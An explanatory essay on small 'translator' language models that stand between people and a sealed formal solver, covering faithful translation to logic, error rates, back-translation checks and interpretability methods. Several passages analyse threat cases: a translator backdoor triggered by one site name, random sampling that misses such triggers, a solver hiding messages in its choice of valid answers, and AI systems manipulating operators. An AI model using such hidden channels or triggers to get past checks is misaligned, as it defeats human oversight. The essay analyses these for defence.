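# What it would mean for an interface language model to be well understood

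## Why put a small language model between people and a powerful solver, and what could it get wrong?

An interface language model translates between people and another computer system. Some proposals for safer AI make such a model the only channel between people and a *solver*, a very powerful system that works on logical and mathematical problems and receives no information about people. The interface model, or *translator*, turns a person's request into a *formal statement*, a problem written in a language with exact rules, such as logic or the proof language Lean, so that a program can check the answer. It then turns the solver's answer into plain language. The argument that this arrangement is safe relies on the translator being small and well understood. Its size is easy to measure, but it is much less clear what "well understood" would have to mean, because engineers do not write a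 language model's rules by hand.

### The design and the reasons for it

Suppose the manager of a repair firm needs a rota for tomorrow night and asks for one in which there is a technician on call for every site. The request goes through these steps:

1. The manager types the request in ordinary English.
2. The translator writes a formal statement of the conditions that the rota must meet.
3. The solver receives the formal statement and nothing else. It searches for a rota and returns one, together with a proof that the rota meets the conditions.
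4. A proof checker, which is a comparatively simple program, goes through the proof and accepts it only if every step follows the rules.
5. The translator turns the accepted answer into an English reply.
6. The manager reads the reply and acts on it.

The proof check works even if the solver is faulty or hostile, because the checker rejects bad proofs. People also have little to read. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to hundreds of pages, but its statement is short. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) bases an approach to oversight on this difference, by having a program check the long proof and a person check that the short formal statement is the one people wanted.

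The reasons for keeping information about people away from the solver go back to Kumar and Garrabrant's 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*, which uses "human models" to mean whatever an AI system learns about human preferences, approval or thinking. Their main worry is that human models make audits less reliable. For example, people might inspect an AI system's design for a city's transit network before they build it. A design that looks good is fair evidence of a good design if the system knows nothing about people, but much weaker evidence if the system has learned what people approve of, because it can then produce designs that look good for that reason alone. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who revises from past exam papers, whose marks rise but become a worse measure of how well the student knows the subject.

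They add that bugs do more damage in a system with a human model. A system that accidentally pursues the wrong goal is less dangerous if the goal concerns abstract puzzles than if it concerns human preferences. A good psychological model of people also makes it much easier for a system to hide its activity from its operators or manipulate them.

Later sketches designed systems around this caution. One pairs a theorem prover, trained only on formal mathematics and then frozen, with a language model that learns from ordinary papers and discussions which formal questions to give the prover. *The case for training frontier AIs on Sumerian-only corpus* proposes a similar division of labour. Developers would train a strong "scientist" AI on a scientific corpus in Sumerian, lock it in a secure environment, and let operators reach it only through a less capable "reporter" model. The reporter would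 translate Sumerian into English when the text concerned medical research and refuse everything else. To manipulate a person, the scientist AI would first have to trick the reporter. The paper presents this as one safety layer among several and does not vouch for the exact design.

A reader commenting on *The case for training frontier AIs on Sumerian-only corpus* objected that talking to people is only one route to harm, and that a system able to break into computers is dangerous even if it never learns a human language. The separation between the solver and people is also incomplete. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even abstract puzzles carry some information about the people who set them, and a solver given many rota problems would presumably learn that technicians need sleep.

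The most important objection for the translator comes from Kumar and Garrabrant themselves, who find it hard to see how anyone could automate the step from a vague task to a correct specification without modelling people. The design puts that model of people in the translator, which has to recover what the manager meant from a loose English sentence and so needs some of the knowledge that the designers withhold from the solver. People now have to trust the translator as they once had to trust the solver, because the solver and the checker both work from the formal statement alone and can't repair the translator's mistakes. Miranda calls a wrong statement with a valid proof "worse than no proof at all", presumably because the proof gives people unearned confidence in the statement.

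### Three senses of "well understood"

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To write a sentence, the program picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A neural network does this calculation through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The network's *parameters*, or weights, are the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. A model with seven billion parameters counts as small today.

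*Training* sets the parameters, which start out as random numbers. A training program feeds text to the network, compares the network's predictions with the fragment that follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right fragment more probable. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. To make a translator, developers can continue the training with pairs of English sentences and formal statements. Nobody writes a rule for handling a sentence with "a" and "every" in it. Any rule the finished model follows is spread across its seven billion parameters, and a person could not learn it by reading them.

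"Well understood" can therefore refer to the model's internal workings, its behaviour or its training data. With the manager's sentence, someone who understood the internal workings could point to the computation that determines how the model renders "a technician … for every site" and explain why it produces that result. Someone who understood the behaviour could say how often the model gets such sentences wrong, and which ones, perhaps without knowing why. Someone who knew the training data could search it for sentences of this shape and see which formal statements accompanied them. Any of these kinds of understanding can exist without the others. For example, a developer can publish all the training data while the computation remains opaque, and a model can have an excellent test record even if nobody knows why it does well. A model with few parameters isn't necessarily understood in any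 of these ways, though its size may make all three easier to achieve.

### One sentence, two formal statements

The manager's sentence has two readings. On the *per-site reading*, every site has some technician on call, possibly a different one for each site. On the *shared reading*, one and the same technician is on call for all of them. English leaves the choice to context. Logic forces it, through the order of the symbols ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is"), which logicians call quantifiers. Let s stand for a site, t for a technician, and OnCall(t, s) for "t is on call for s". Then:

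- Per-site: ∀s ∃t OnCall(t, s)
- Shared: ∃t ∀s OnCall(t, s)

A rota for three sites shows the difference:

| Site | On call |
|---|---|
| Northgate | Ana |
| Harbour | Ben |
| Mill Lane | Chloe |

The rota satisfies the per-site formula because every site has a name beside it. It does not satisfy the shared formula, which requires the same name in all three rows. Any rota that satisfies the shared formula also satisfies the per-site one, because the shared technician covers every site, but the converse is not true.

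Either mix-up gives the manager a wrong answer. If the manager wanted cover at each site and the translator wrote the shared formula, the solver will assign one person to all three sites or prove that no acceptable rota exists. If the manager wanted one person who could answer any alarm and the translator wrote the per-site formula, the solver will return Ana, Ben and Chloe, with a valid proof that they satisfy the formula it was given.

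No syntax check can tell the two formulas apart. Both give OnCall a technician and a site, in that order, and introduce every variable with a quantifier, as the rules of logic require. They contain the same symbols and have the same length, and Lean would compile both.

The same swap occurs in mathematics. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum, meaning that there is a point x with f(y) ≤ f(x) for every point y. With the quantifiers swapped, the statement becomes that for every y there is an x with f(y) ≤ f(x), which is trivially true because x can be y itself. The swapped version compiles and a prover proves it immediately, but the proof doesn't show that f attains a maximum.

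A *faithful translation* is a formal statement that has the meaning the person intended, beyond being well-formed. *MathAtlas* (2026), a collection of mathematical texts for testing translators, builds the distinction into its scoring: a formal statement counts as correct only if it compiles and also matches the meaning of its source. Mohammad and Sheikh go further and define degrees of faithfulness. Let N be the English sentence, F the formal statement, and D the spread of formal statements that competent readers would accept as expressing N. Then F is ε-faithful to N if

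Pr[T ⊢ F ↔ I] ≥ 1 − ε, for I drawn at random from D.

The expression T ⊢ F ↔ I means that the background theory T proves F and I equivalent. If nine in ten competent readers take the manager's sentence in the per-site sense, the per-site formula is 0.1-faithful and the shared formula is only 0.9-faithful.

The definition works well for the rota, since whether the two formulas agree depends on who is on call where. It works badly for settled mathematics, because any two statements that a theory proves are provably equivalent within it. By this standard, the trivial statement about f(y) ≤ f(x) would be a faithful rendering of the theorem about maxima. Min, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Theory-Level Autoformalization* that, under unrestricted equivalence, 1 + 1 = 2 is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. They conclude that there is no sound automated way to check a formal statement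 directly against its informal source. Another limitation is that the definition describes what competent readers would accept, and a particular manager may have meant the minority reading.

### How often a statement compiles and is still wrong

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) report the most informative measurements in *Beyond Compilation*. They gave translation systems 227 statements from four university mathematics textbooks and counted an output as acceptable if it compiled in Lean and two language models from different companies both graded its faithfulness at nine or ten out of ten. For an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with tools for searching Lean's library and testing code, 87.2% of outputs compiled but only 57.7% were acceptable. Human reviewers checked all 67 outputs that compiled but failed the grading, and a majority of the reviewers confirmed 54 as translation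 errors. Those errors affected 23.8% of all the statements and more than a quarter of those that compiled.

Results for Kimina-Autoformalizer-7B bear more directly on the design because it is small, with about seven billion parameters, and was trained specifically for this task. According to a review by two newer language models, whose judgements Zhang and colleagues had compared with human ones, 20.3% of its outputs compiled but had the wrong meaning. No specialist translator in the test had more than 13.8% of its outputs accepted, so more of Kimina's compiling statements were wrong than right.

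Newer and stronger models do far better. On a single attempt, GPT-6 Astra compiled 94.3% of the statements and Claude Opus 5.5 compiled 96.0%. The same kind of review found one translation error among GPT-6 Astra's rejected outputs and three among Claude Opus 5.5's. These counts are a minimum because nobody reviewed the accepted outputs, and the textbooks may have been in both models' training data. The trend is still clear, and it is awkward for the design because the safety argument depends on using a small model, while the systems that now translate well are leading commercial models.

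The tests also show that a syntax check can make matters worse when a translator uses it as a guide. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 statements that compiled, nine of which failed the test of meaning. When Zhang and colleagues let the system see Lean's error messages and try again, 203 statements compiled and 76 of those failed. Good translations also increased, from 45 to 127. But a system trying to clear error messages can do so by changing what the statement means.

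### Four kinds of failure and what would catch them

A translator can make errors at random, out of habit, in response to a trigger, or in the reply. Three checks can guard against these errors: a syntax check, a translation of the formal statement back into English, and an expert's reading of the formal statement. Each check lowers the standard that the translator itself has to meet.

A **random error** is a slip without a pattern. For example, the translator writes the per-site formula on most runs and the shared formula on one run in twenty, and nothing in the request explains the difference. A syntax check removes slips that break the grammar, which are common in Lean. About three quarters of GPT-5.2's first attempts in the textbook test did not compile. But the check is nearly useless against slips like the on-call one. When Mohammad and Sheikh swapped quantifiers in mathematical statements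 by a mechanical rule, Lean's check caught 7% of the swaps. Translation back into English caught 66%, and a language model that compared the English directly with the formal statement caught 74%, at a setting that raised false alarms on about 3% of faithful statements. A translator's own slips may be easier or harder to spot than these planted errors.

Translation back into English works better when the model that does it has not seen the request. In *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), one language model described the formal statement without seeing the request, and another compared that description with the request. The method caught 88% of the wrong statements in Lean and 94% of the wrong contracts in Dafny, a language in which programmers specify what a program must guarantee. All 182 of those wrong contracts had passed Dafny's own verifier. In one of the paper's examples,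 the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The method also wrongly flagged between 8% and 22% of faithful statements, depending on the language. The share of wrong statements caught fell by six to nine percentage points when the describing model could see the request, as a translator checking its own work on the manager's message would.

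Either formula could be translated back into English as "there is a technician on call for every site", the same ambiguous sentence the manager typed. The translation has to be more explicit than the original, for example "one and the same technician is on call for all the sites".

Repetition also helps against random error. If a translator gets one request in twenty wrong and its runs are independent, two runs will both be wrong one time in four hundred. For a simple logic, a program can test whether the two formulas are equivalent.

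An expert would notice the swapped symbols in the on-call formula at a glance, but errors in longer statements are harder to spot. *ReForm* (2025) reports errors of meaning in 16.4% of the human-written formal statements in miniF2F and 38.5% of those in ProofNet, two standard collections of formalised mathematics. Min and colleagues cite a separate count for ProofNet of 118 mistakes in 371 problems, or 31.8%. The gap between the two ProofNet figures suggests that the count depends heavily on who checks the statements. One statement in the textbook test claimed that a nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition but lacks the identity. Three reviewers gave that translation 10, 5 and 2 points out of 10.

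A **systematic misreading** is a mistake the translator makes whenever a certain form of words comes up. For example, it might read every sentence of the form "there is a … for every …" as saying that a single thing is shared by all. The resulting formulas pass the syntax check, and repeating the translation doesn't expose the mistake because the runs agree. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested a longer check on Texas traffic and wildlife law. A language model translated each rule into logic, back into English, and into logic again, and a program then tested whether the two formulas were equivalent. After automatic repairs, rules that failed the test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed, so the test is informative. But if the first translation drops a condition and the last one reproduces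 the omission, the formulas match and both are wrong. About 16% of the rules that passed still showed drift, by a measure that Amrollahi and colleagues consider noisy.

Ordinary translation has the same problem. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on finding discrepancies in multilingual manuals for farm machinery, reviews the evidence. A bad translation of the idiom "tit for tat" produced a perfect result when translated back, and a backward system can make a wrong translation look right by restoring the content of the original. In a study with 52 users of machine translation, back-translation raised their confidence but did not improve the quality of their translations. But it alerted physicians to a critical error in a medication instruction more often than an automatic quality score did. The manager, who cannot read logic, is more like the 52 users than the physicians.

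An interface model can systematically misread people by correcting their mistakes, which is easy to mistake for good service. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean. Experts judged that it unfaithfully translated 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (about 19%). A common cause was that the system repaired a student's small slip, such as a missing transpose in a matrix product, despite instructions to keep the student's meaning even when it was wrong. A translator that does this is least reliable when a person has made a mistake and most needs to see it.

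An expert who reads a few dozen formulas has a good chance of noticing a fixed habit, unless the expert shares it. The expert also has to read the definitions that the formulas use. If OnCall(t, s) means only that t's name is on the site's contact sheet, the per-site formula can have its quantifiers in the right order and still not guarantee that anyone will be on call tomorrow night. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (Ilin and Nugent, 2026) describes a largely automatic formalisation of a theorem of Grothendieck's. It compiled without gaps, but an expert found serious problems in it, some of them in the definitions. AI agents then dealt well with local criticisms that a program could check, but remained weak at choosing definitions.

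**Failure on a trigger.** A translator might handle the on-call sentence correctly for every site except Harbour, where it swaps the quantifiers. The cause could be an accident of training or a deliberate backdoor. The syntax check would again miss the swap, because both versions of the formula are well-formed. Having a different model translate the formal statement back into English for every live request can catch it. If the same model does both jobs, the word "Harbour" will probably survive into the formal statement and may trigger a second swap that hides the first.

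Whether an expert reader catches the swap depends on how many statements they read. An expert who reads every statement will catch it. If the expert instead reads a random share p of the statements and always recognises the error, the chance of catching it at least once when the trigger comes up k times is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a 1% sample and five triggered requests, that is just under 5%. A sample of this size can give a good estimate of the rate of random errors and still miss a failure that somebody planned.

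**A bad reply.** The last kind of failure happens when the translator puts the solver's answer back into plain language. It can misreport the answer, for instance by dropping a condition or by presenting "no rota satisfies this formula" as "you need more staff". It can also mislead with a true statement. Given the rota with Ana, Ben and Chloe, the reply "there is a technician on call for every site" is true, but a manager who wanted one person for all three sites will read it as confirmation. Errors in this direction seem to be rarer. In the expert review of *LeanSide*, four of the 40 unfaithful cases involved the translation back into English, and three of those four already contained an error in the formal statement. But they do occur in harder material. Amrollahi and colleagues found that exceptions in the Texas statutes tended to come back as positive restatements, and the next step then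 derived the opposite meaning from them.

A syntax check doesn't work on an English reply. The counterpart of back-translation is to formalise the reply and test it against the solver's answer, which is essentially what the second half of the loop on Texas law does. An expert can also compare the reply with the formal answer, but that requires reading both, which a manager who needs the translator cannot do.

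The reply can also carry content that nobody asked for. Many problems have many valid answers, and a proof checker accepts any of them, so a solver has some choice in which answer it returns and how it arranges it. In principle, the solver could use that choice to encode a message, which the translator could pass on to the manager as advice. The proof checker would not catch this, because it tests only validity. The Sumerian proposal addresses the danger with a reporter that refuses to translate anything off its topic, so the safeguard is only as dependable as the reporter. An expert reader can strike out any part of a reply that doesn't address the request, but a message hidden in the choice among valid rotas would look like an ordinary rota.

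## What counts as understanding a neural network?

Checks on a translator's output can miss a habit that the checkers share, or a swap that happens only for one site. Someone who knew how the translator computes its formulas could look for such faults directly. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the research field that tries to supply this knowledge by explaining a network's behaviour through the computations its parts carry out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal with it. This definition is broad enough to include both an engineer who can make one useful change to a network and someone who can predict everything the network will do.

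Suppose researchers report finding an *order part* in the translator, a piece of the network that becomes active when a sentence has the per-site reading and then makes the model write ∀s before ∃t. When the order part is inactive, the model writes ∃t first. The order part need not be a single neuron, the smallest unit of a network, because neurons often respond to several unrelated things. It could be a pattern of activity across many neurons, or a group of weights that work together. To show that they understand the order part, the researchers could describe what it does, predict the translator's behaviour on new sentences, change its behaviour as intended by editing the network, rebuild the part from their description, or show that the description is much shorter than the part itself.

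### Five tests, and how to pass them without understanding

Description is the easiest. Researchers usually collect the inputs on which a part is most active and look for what they have in common. For the order part they might find "a nurse on every ward" and "a fire door on every floor". But people find patterns readily, and Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that this method yields plausible meanings even for arbitrarily chosen patterns of activity. In a study of BERT, an early language model, human annotators gave the same pattern of activity very different meanings depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. The order part might really respond to sentences about buildings, most of which happen to have the per-site reading.

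Testing predictions can expose that mistake. The researchers choose a sentence for which the topic and the reading lead to different predictions, such as "there is a master key that opens every site", and write down in advance what the order part and the translator will do. If the part becomes active, their description was wrong. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to make AI research more scientific, recommends such tests, where the supposed mechanism still applies but the likely shortcuts fail. Even so, a logician who has never looked inside the translator could predict most of its formulas by reading the English. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore proposes asking whether an explanation is more informative than reading the prompt. For the translator, the predictions that meet this standard are mostly about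 its errors.

Editing has produced some of the field's most persuasive results. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) uses one of them as its benchmark. Researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model made by Anthropic, for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found that an internal feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The same experiment on the translator would be to switch on the order part while the model processes the master-key sentence. The quantifiers should swap places, and the rest of the formula should stay the same.

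People can change a network without understanding it. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) edited a small language model by hand so that it would complete emoticons with the letter "o". They also made the change by further training, which requires no knowledge of what any part does. Training on 947 examples achieved the effect and disturbed the model's other behaviour less than the hand edit did. So a successful edit supports an explanation only if the researchers used the explanation to decide which part to change and to predict what would stay the same. Sharkey and colleagues go further and require that the explanation help people reach a goal at least as well as the alternatives do.

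To rebuild the order part, a programmer would write a replacement using only the researchers' description, put it into the translator, and check whether the formulas stay the same. Researchers have done this for the part of an image-recognition network that detects curves, and *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) reports rebuilding entire small models from 200-word descriptions. A wrong description seems unlikely to pass this test, because it should produce a wrong copy.

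Yet a method from 2026 shows that a largely false description can pass such a test. In a *natural language autoencoder*, one language model turns a network's internal state at some moment, a long list of numbers, into a short English text, and a second turns the text back into numbers. Training rewards the pair for recovering the original numbers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out that this objective doesn't require the text's meaning to relate to the state it describes. Šekrst and Geld conclude that a good match between the recovered and original numbers shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the state.

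*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a model about as large as the small specialist translators. One autoencoder began training on plausible descriptions and another on deliberately false ones. By the end of training, the first recovered 70% of the variation in the internal states and the second recovered 68%, although a language model acting as judge found 99.3% of the second one's claims implausible. Even the first made plausible claims only 7.6% of the time. The second probably did almost as well because its false descriptions still quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word carries much of the information needed to recover the state.

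The method does better on the editing test. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description of its internal state. They turned the difference between the original and edited descriptions into a change to the model's state, and about half the time the model changed its rhyme to match. So these descriptions have some connection with what the model does, but a reader still can't assume that any particular sentence in them is true.

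Brevity matters because the translator's weights are already a complete and accurate account of it, from which anyone could rebuild it, but they are unreadable. Brevity is hard to measure, though. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes between the number of things an explanation refers to, the length of the explanation, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. "One order part" counts as a single thing even if it takes a million numbers to specify. Brevity can also conflict with accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that a circuit can match the model's computation and still be too large for anyone to understand.

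### Switching parts off

Researchers test whether a behaviour depends on a part by *ablation*, which means switching the part off, or fixing its value, and running the network again. If the translator gets the quantifier order right only half the time when the order part alone is switched off, that part was *necessary*. A set of parts is *sufficient* if the translator still gets the order right when everything outside the set is switched off.

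The two results can differ because networks often contain backups. Suppose the researchers propose a *circuit*, a set of connected parts that together carry out one behaviour. Theirs has a reader part, which finds the words "a" and "every", and the order part. Suppose also that the translator has a backup that takes over when the order part fails, which the researchers haven't noticed. With invented figures, the share of sentences with the right quantifier order would look like this:

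| Switched off | Whole translator | Proposed circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 95% |
| Order part | 95% | 50% |

The top row shows that the circuit is sufficient. The bottom row shows that the order part isn't necessary in the whole translator, and that the circuit leaves something out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the standard definition of a *complete* circuit, which covers this case. Let M be the model, C the circuit and F the score. Then C is complete if

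|F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)| is small for every set K of parts in C,

where ∖ means "with these parts removed". Here, with K as the order part, the difference is 45 percentage points. Adding the backup to the circuit fixes the problem. It might then look idle, because removing it alone changes nothing. The definition of a *minimal* circuit allows for this by asking only that each part make a difference after the removal of some set of the others, and the backup does so once the order part is gone. In practice, completeness, minimality and a close match to the model's behaviour pull against one another, and researchers can't always achieve all three.

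Bushnaq and colleagues also point out that two parts may push the output in opposite directions and cancel out, so that switching off both changes nothing while switching off either one changes the answer. A researcher who removes all the apparently unused parts at once would wrongly conclude that neither plays a role. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require that removing any combination of the unused parts leave the output unchanged. A hundred parts have about 10³⁰ combinations, which is too many to try, so the method samples some at random and searches for the most damaging ones.

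Setting a part to zero can also put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use, and the network may then behave oddly for reasons unrelated to that part. Researchers can avoid some of this by copying in a value from a different sentence. For example, they could run the translator on "each site has its own technician on call" with the order part's value taken from "one technician is on call for all the sites". If the formula switches to the shared reading, the order part carries the information about which reading to use. The experiment tests only the difference between the two sentences, so researchers can't use it to learn how the translator identified both as being about technicians.

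Researchers call an explanation *faithful* when it matches the computation the model performs, which is a different sense of the word from the one in "faithful translation". They don't agree on how to measure this. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) analyses eight existing measures and argues that the word leaves open what to compare. A developer who calls an explanation of a translator faithful should therefore name the test it passed.

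### Loss recovered and compute recovered

Many methods produce a simplified copy of a network, containing only the parts that the explanation covers. Researchers can then measure how much worse the copy is at predicting text. The usual measure is *loss*, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each word fragment that really came next. Lower is better. The small model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied has a loss of 2.71, so it is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 15 equally likely fragments (e^2.71 ≈ 15). A copy that used only the parts marked as important for each prediction had a loss of 2.94, equivalent to choosing among 19.

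To judge whether that increase is large, many papers report *loss recovered*, which compares the copy with a crippled version of the network:

loss recovered = (crippled loss − copy's loss) / (crippled loss − original loss)

Researchers usually set the activity they are studying to zero, which can leave the network little better than random guessing. Guessing among the 50,277 fragments in the model's vocabulary with equal probability gives a loss of ln 50,277, or about 10.83. Against that baseline, the copy recovers (10.83 − 2.94) / (10.83 − 2.71), or 97% of the loss.

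*Compute recovered* compares the copy with the original model at earlier stages of its training. Researchers find the point in training when the original had the same loss as the copy, and report the share of the total training computation used by then. For the same copy, the figure is 11.8%, which means it predicts text only as well as the original did that early in training.

The two figures are so far apart because training makes quick progress at first and slow progress later. A model soon learns which words are common and which tend to follow one another, and this brings its loss most of the way down from 10.83. The rest of training makes small improvements, which include much of what makes the model useful. Loss recovered gives a copy full credit for the easy early progress. The same increase in loss also matters more in a well-trained model, since half a unit is a small step early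 in training and a very large one near the end. The interpretability company Goodfire recently found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a model raised its loss by only 2.9%, according to a summary by testingthewaters. The same caution applies here, because in the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, an increase of about 5% was equivalent to losing nearly three quarters of the training compute.

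The best-known use of this comparison is from 2024, when OpenAI applied a *sparse autoencoder* to GPT-4. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary, in the hope that each entry will stand for something a person can recognise. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* used a dictionary of 16 million entries. When OpenAI replaced the activity of a single layer of GPT-4, one of its many stages of calculation, with the rewritten version, the model performed like one trained with about 10% of the compute. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* suggested that a full map of such a model might need billions or trillions of entries. The 10% figure does not measure how much of GPT-4 anyone understood, and OpenAI said that it had no good way to check whether its interpretations of the entries were valid.

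Compute recovered also has weaknesses. Comparisons between models are valid only if their developers trained them about equally efficiently, and calculating it requires the model's training records or an estimate based on other models. More importantly for the translator, it still depends on an average over ordinary text. Suppose the choice between ∀ and ∃ comes up once in 10,000 fragments, and the copy's probability for the right symbol falls from 95% to 50%. The average loss then rises by ln(0.95/0.5)/10,000, or about 0.00006. The copy would have lost all ability to tell the per-site reading from the shared one, but neither measure would show it. A better measure for a translator is the share of requests on which the copy and the original write equivalent formulas, with extra weight on requests where a small slip changes the meaning.

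### Choosing between rival explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi begin with two teams that studied how a model performs the same algorithmic task. The teams' explanations each appeared valid but contradicted each other. To help researchers choose between such explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a list of "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science. These are qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true.

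An explanation must first be mechanistic. It has to be about the network itself, refer to things that exist inside it, trace the causes step by step, and make predictions that could turn out false. "The translator usually gives the per-site reading because most of its training examples used it" is not mechanistic because it leaves out every step inside the network, though it may be true and useful.

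Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat three virtues as the most important for choosing among the explanations that qualify. One is simplicity. Another, which they call fruitfulness, is success on data that wasn't available when the researchers formed the explanation. They also want an explanation to be *hard to vary*, meaning that nobody can improve it with a small patch. They define this with a score,

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E),

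where Acc(E) is the probability that explanation E gives to the observed data and k(E) is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if every small change to it lowers the score.

Adding an exception to an explanation raises its score only if the exception improves the fit to the data by more bits than it adds in complexity. Suppose the researchers' explanation is that the order part always gives the right order, with an allowance for rare slips, so that it gives a swapped formula a probability of 1/16. Each swap in the data then lowers the score by 4 bits (using logarithms to base 2). Suppose also that adding "except when the site is Harbour" makes the explanation 20 bits more complex. If the data contain three swaps at Harbour, the exception recovers at most 12 bits, so the simpler explanation scores higher. With six swaps, it recovers up to 24 bits and is worth including.

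This makes sense in science because it stops people from rescuing a bad theory by adding more and more exceptions. For a translator, however, it means that the preferred explanation can leave out a rare failure and will leave out a planted trigger that has never appeared in the data. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) also divides the quality of an explanation into faithfulness and complexity, and the same problem arises wherever people measure faithfulness as an average over ordinary inputs. An auditor looking for backdoors would have to give rare inputs much more weight than their frequency suggests.

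Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value explanations that account for many behaviours with the same few parts. They find circuit research weak here because most of it studies one circuit at a time and pays little attention to how circuits combine. A real request such as "No technician should be on call for every site two nights running" combines a negation, two quantifiers and a condition about time, and separate explanations of how the translator handles each one might not add up to an explanation of how it handles the sentence. One approach that does better by their criteria turns an explanation into a mathematical proof about the model's performance.

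### Some inputs or all inputs

A *local* explanation covers what a network does on chosen inputs, such as how the translator turned the manager's sentence into the per-site formula. A *global* explanation covers what a part of the network does on every input. The Dallas experiment gives a local explanation, since it shows that the Texas feature mattered for that question but not what the feature does on other inputs.

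Local explanations of a network don't automatically combine into a global one. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately absurd example. For each input in a collection, someone invents a separate piece of network that produces the right output and declares it the only active part. The result is a giant lookup table. It matches the model on the whole collection but fails on anything new, and its inventor never had to look inside the model.

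Their requirement about removing parts in any combination rules this out. It also tests whether separate explanations can be combined. Suppose one set of parts explains the translator's formula for a request about Northgate, and another set explains its formula for a request about Mill Lane. The translator should still write both formulas when the researchers run the two sets together. If the sets interfere with each other, the researchers have two separate explanations but no single account of the translator. Bushnaq and colleagues say they don't yet know how strictly to apply the requirement, because a search for damaging combinations can eventually break even explanations that look right.

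Simplified copies cause similar trouble on unfamiliar inputs. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) describes experiments with small models trained on nested brackets and on completing computer code. The copies matched the models well on familiar inputs but less well on inputs with new structures. Sometimes the model handled the new structure and the copy failed. In other cases the copy did better than the model, which would be more dangerous in a translator because people who studied the copy would conclude that the translator handles deeply nested sentences when it gets them wrong. The post by testingthewaters lists other inputs worth trying, including gibberish, malicious prompts and odd strings known to trigger strange behaviour. For the rota translator, these might include a site name that never appeared in training, or a request with a pasted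 email that contains its own instructions.

Local explanations are still useful after something has gone wrong. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions of the model's internal states to trace the fault to training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. A firm could investigate a bad rota in the same way.

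To rely on the translator in advance, though, people need global explanations. The manager can type anything, and an account of how the translator handles Northgate does not rule out a swap at Harbour. A global explanation of the order part alone would not be enough, because another part could overrule it when the word "Harbour" appears. People would need to know how every part that can change the formula's meaning behaves on all inputs. They could leave other parts unexplained, such as those that choose variable names, but only after showing that no input lets those parts affect the meaning.

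## How much of a small language model has been explained so far?

Nobody appears to have published an account of that kind for any language model. The most complete attempt is by Bushnaq and colleagues, which Goodfire published in May 2026. They trained a model with four layers and 67 million parameters on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text, and then tried to take every layer apart. The model has about one hundredth as many parameters as a specialist translator such as Kimina-Autoformalizer-7B and would be no use for writing logic. If size were the main obstacle to understanding language models, it should be possible to understand one this small.

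### Splitting the weights into pieces

A layer of a neural network multiplies a list of numbers by a *weight matrix*, which is a table of parameters. *Adversarial parameter decomposition*, the Goodfire method, writes each of these matrices as a sum of much simpler ones:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term in the sum except the last is a *rank-one* matrix, built from two lists of numbers, u and v. The entry in row j and column k is the jth number in u multiplied by the kth number in v. For example, u = (1, 2) and v = (3, 1, 0) give a matrix with the rows (3, 1, 0) and (6, 2, 0). The last term, Δ, is what remains of the original matrix after subtracting the other terms, and training keeps it small.

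A rank-one piece multiplies the incoming list by v, number by number, and adds up the results to get a single score. It then adds u, scaled by that score, to the output. If the incoming list is (1, 1, 5), the score is 3 + 1 + 0 = 4 and the piece adds (4, 8) to the output. A piece is easier to study than a whole matrix because researchers only have to find out what makes the score large and what effect u has later on.

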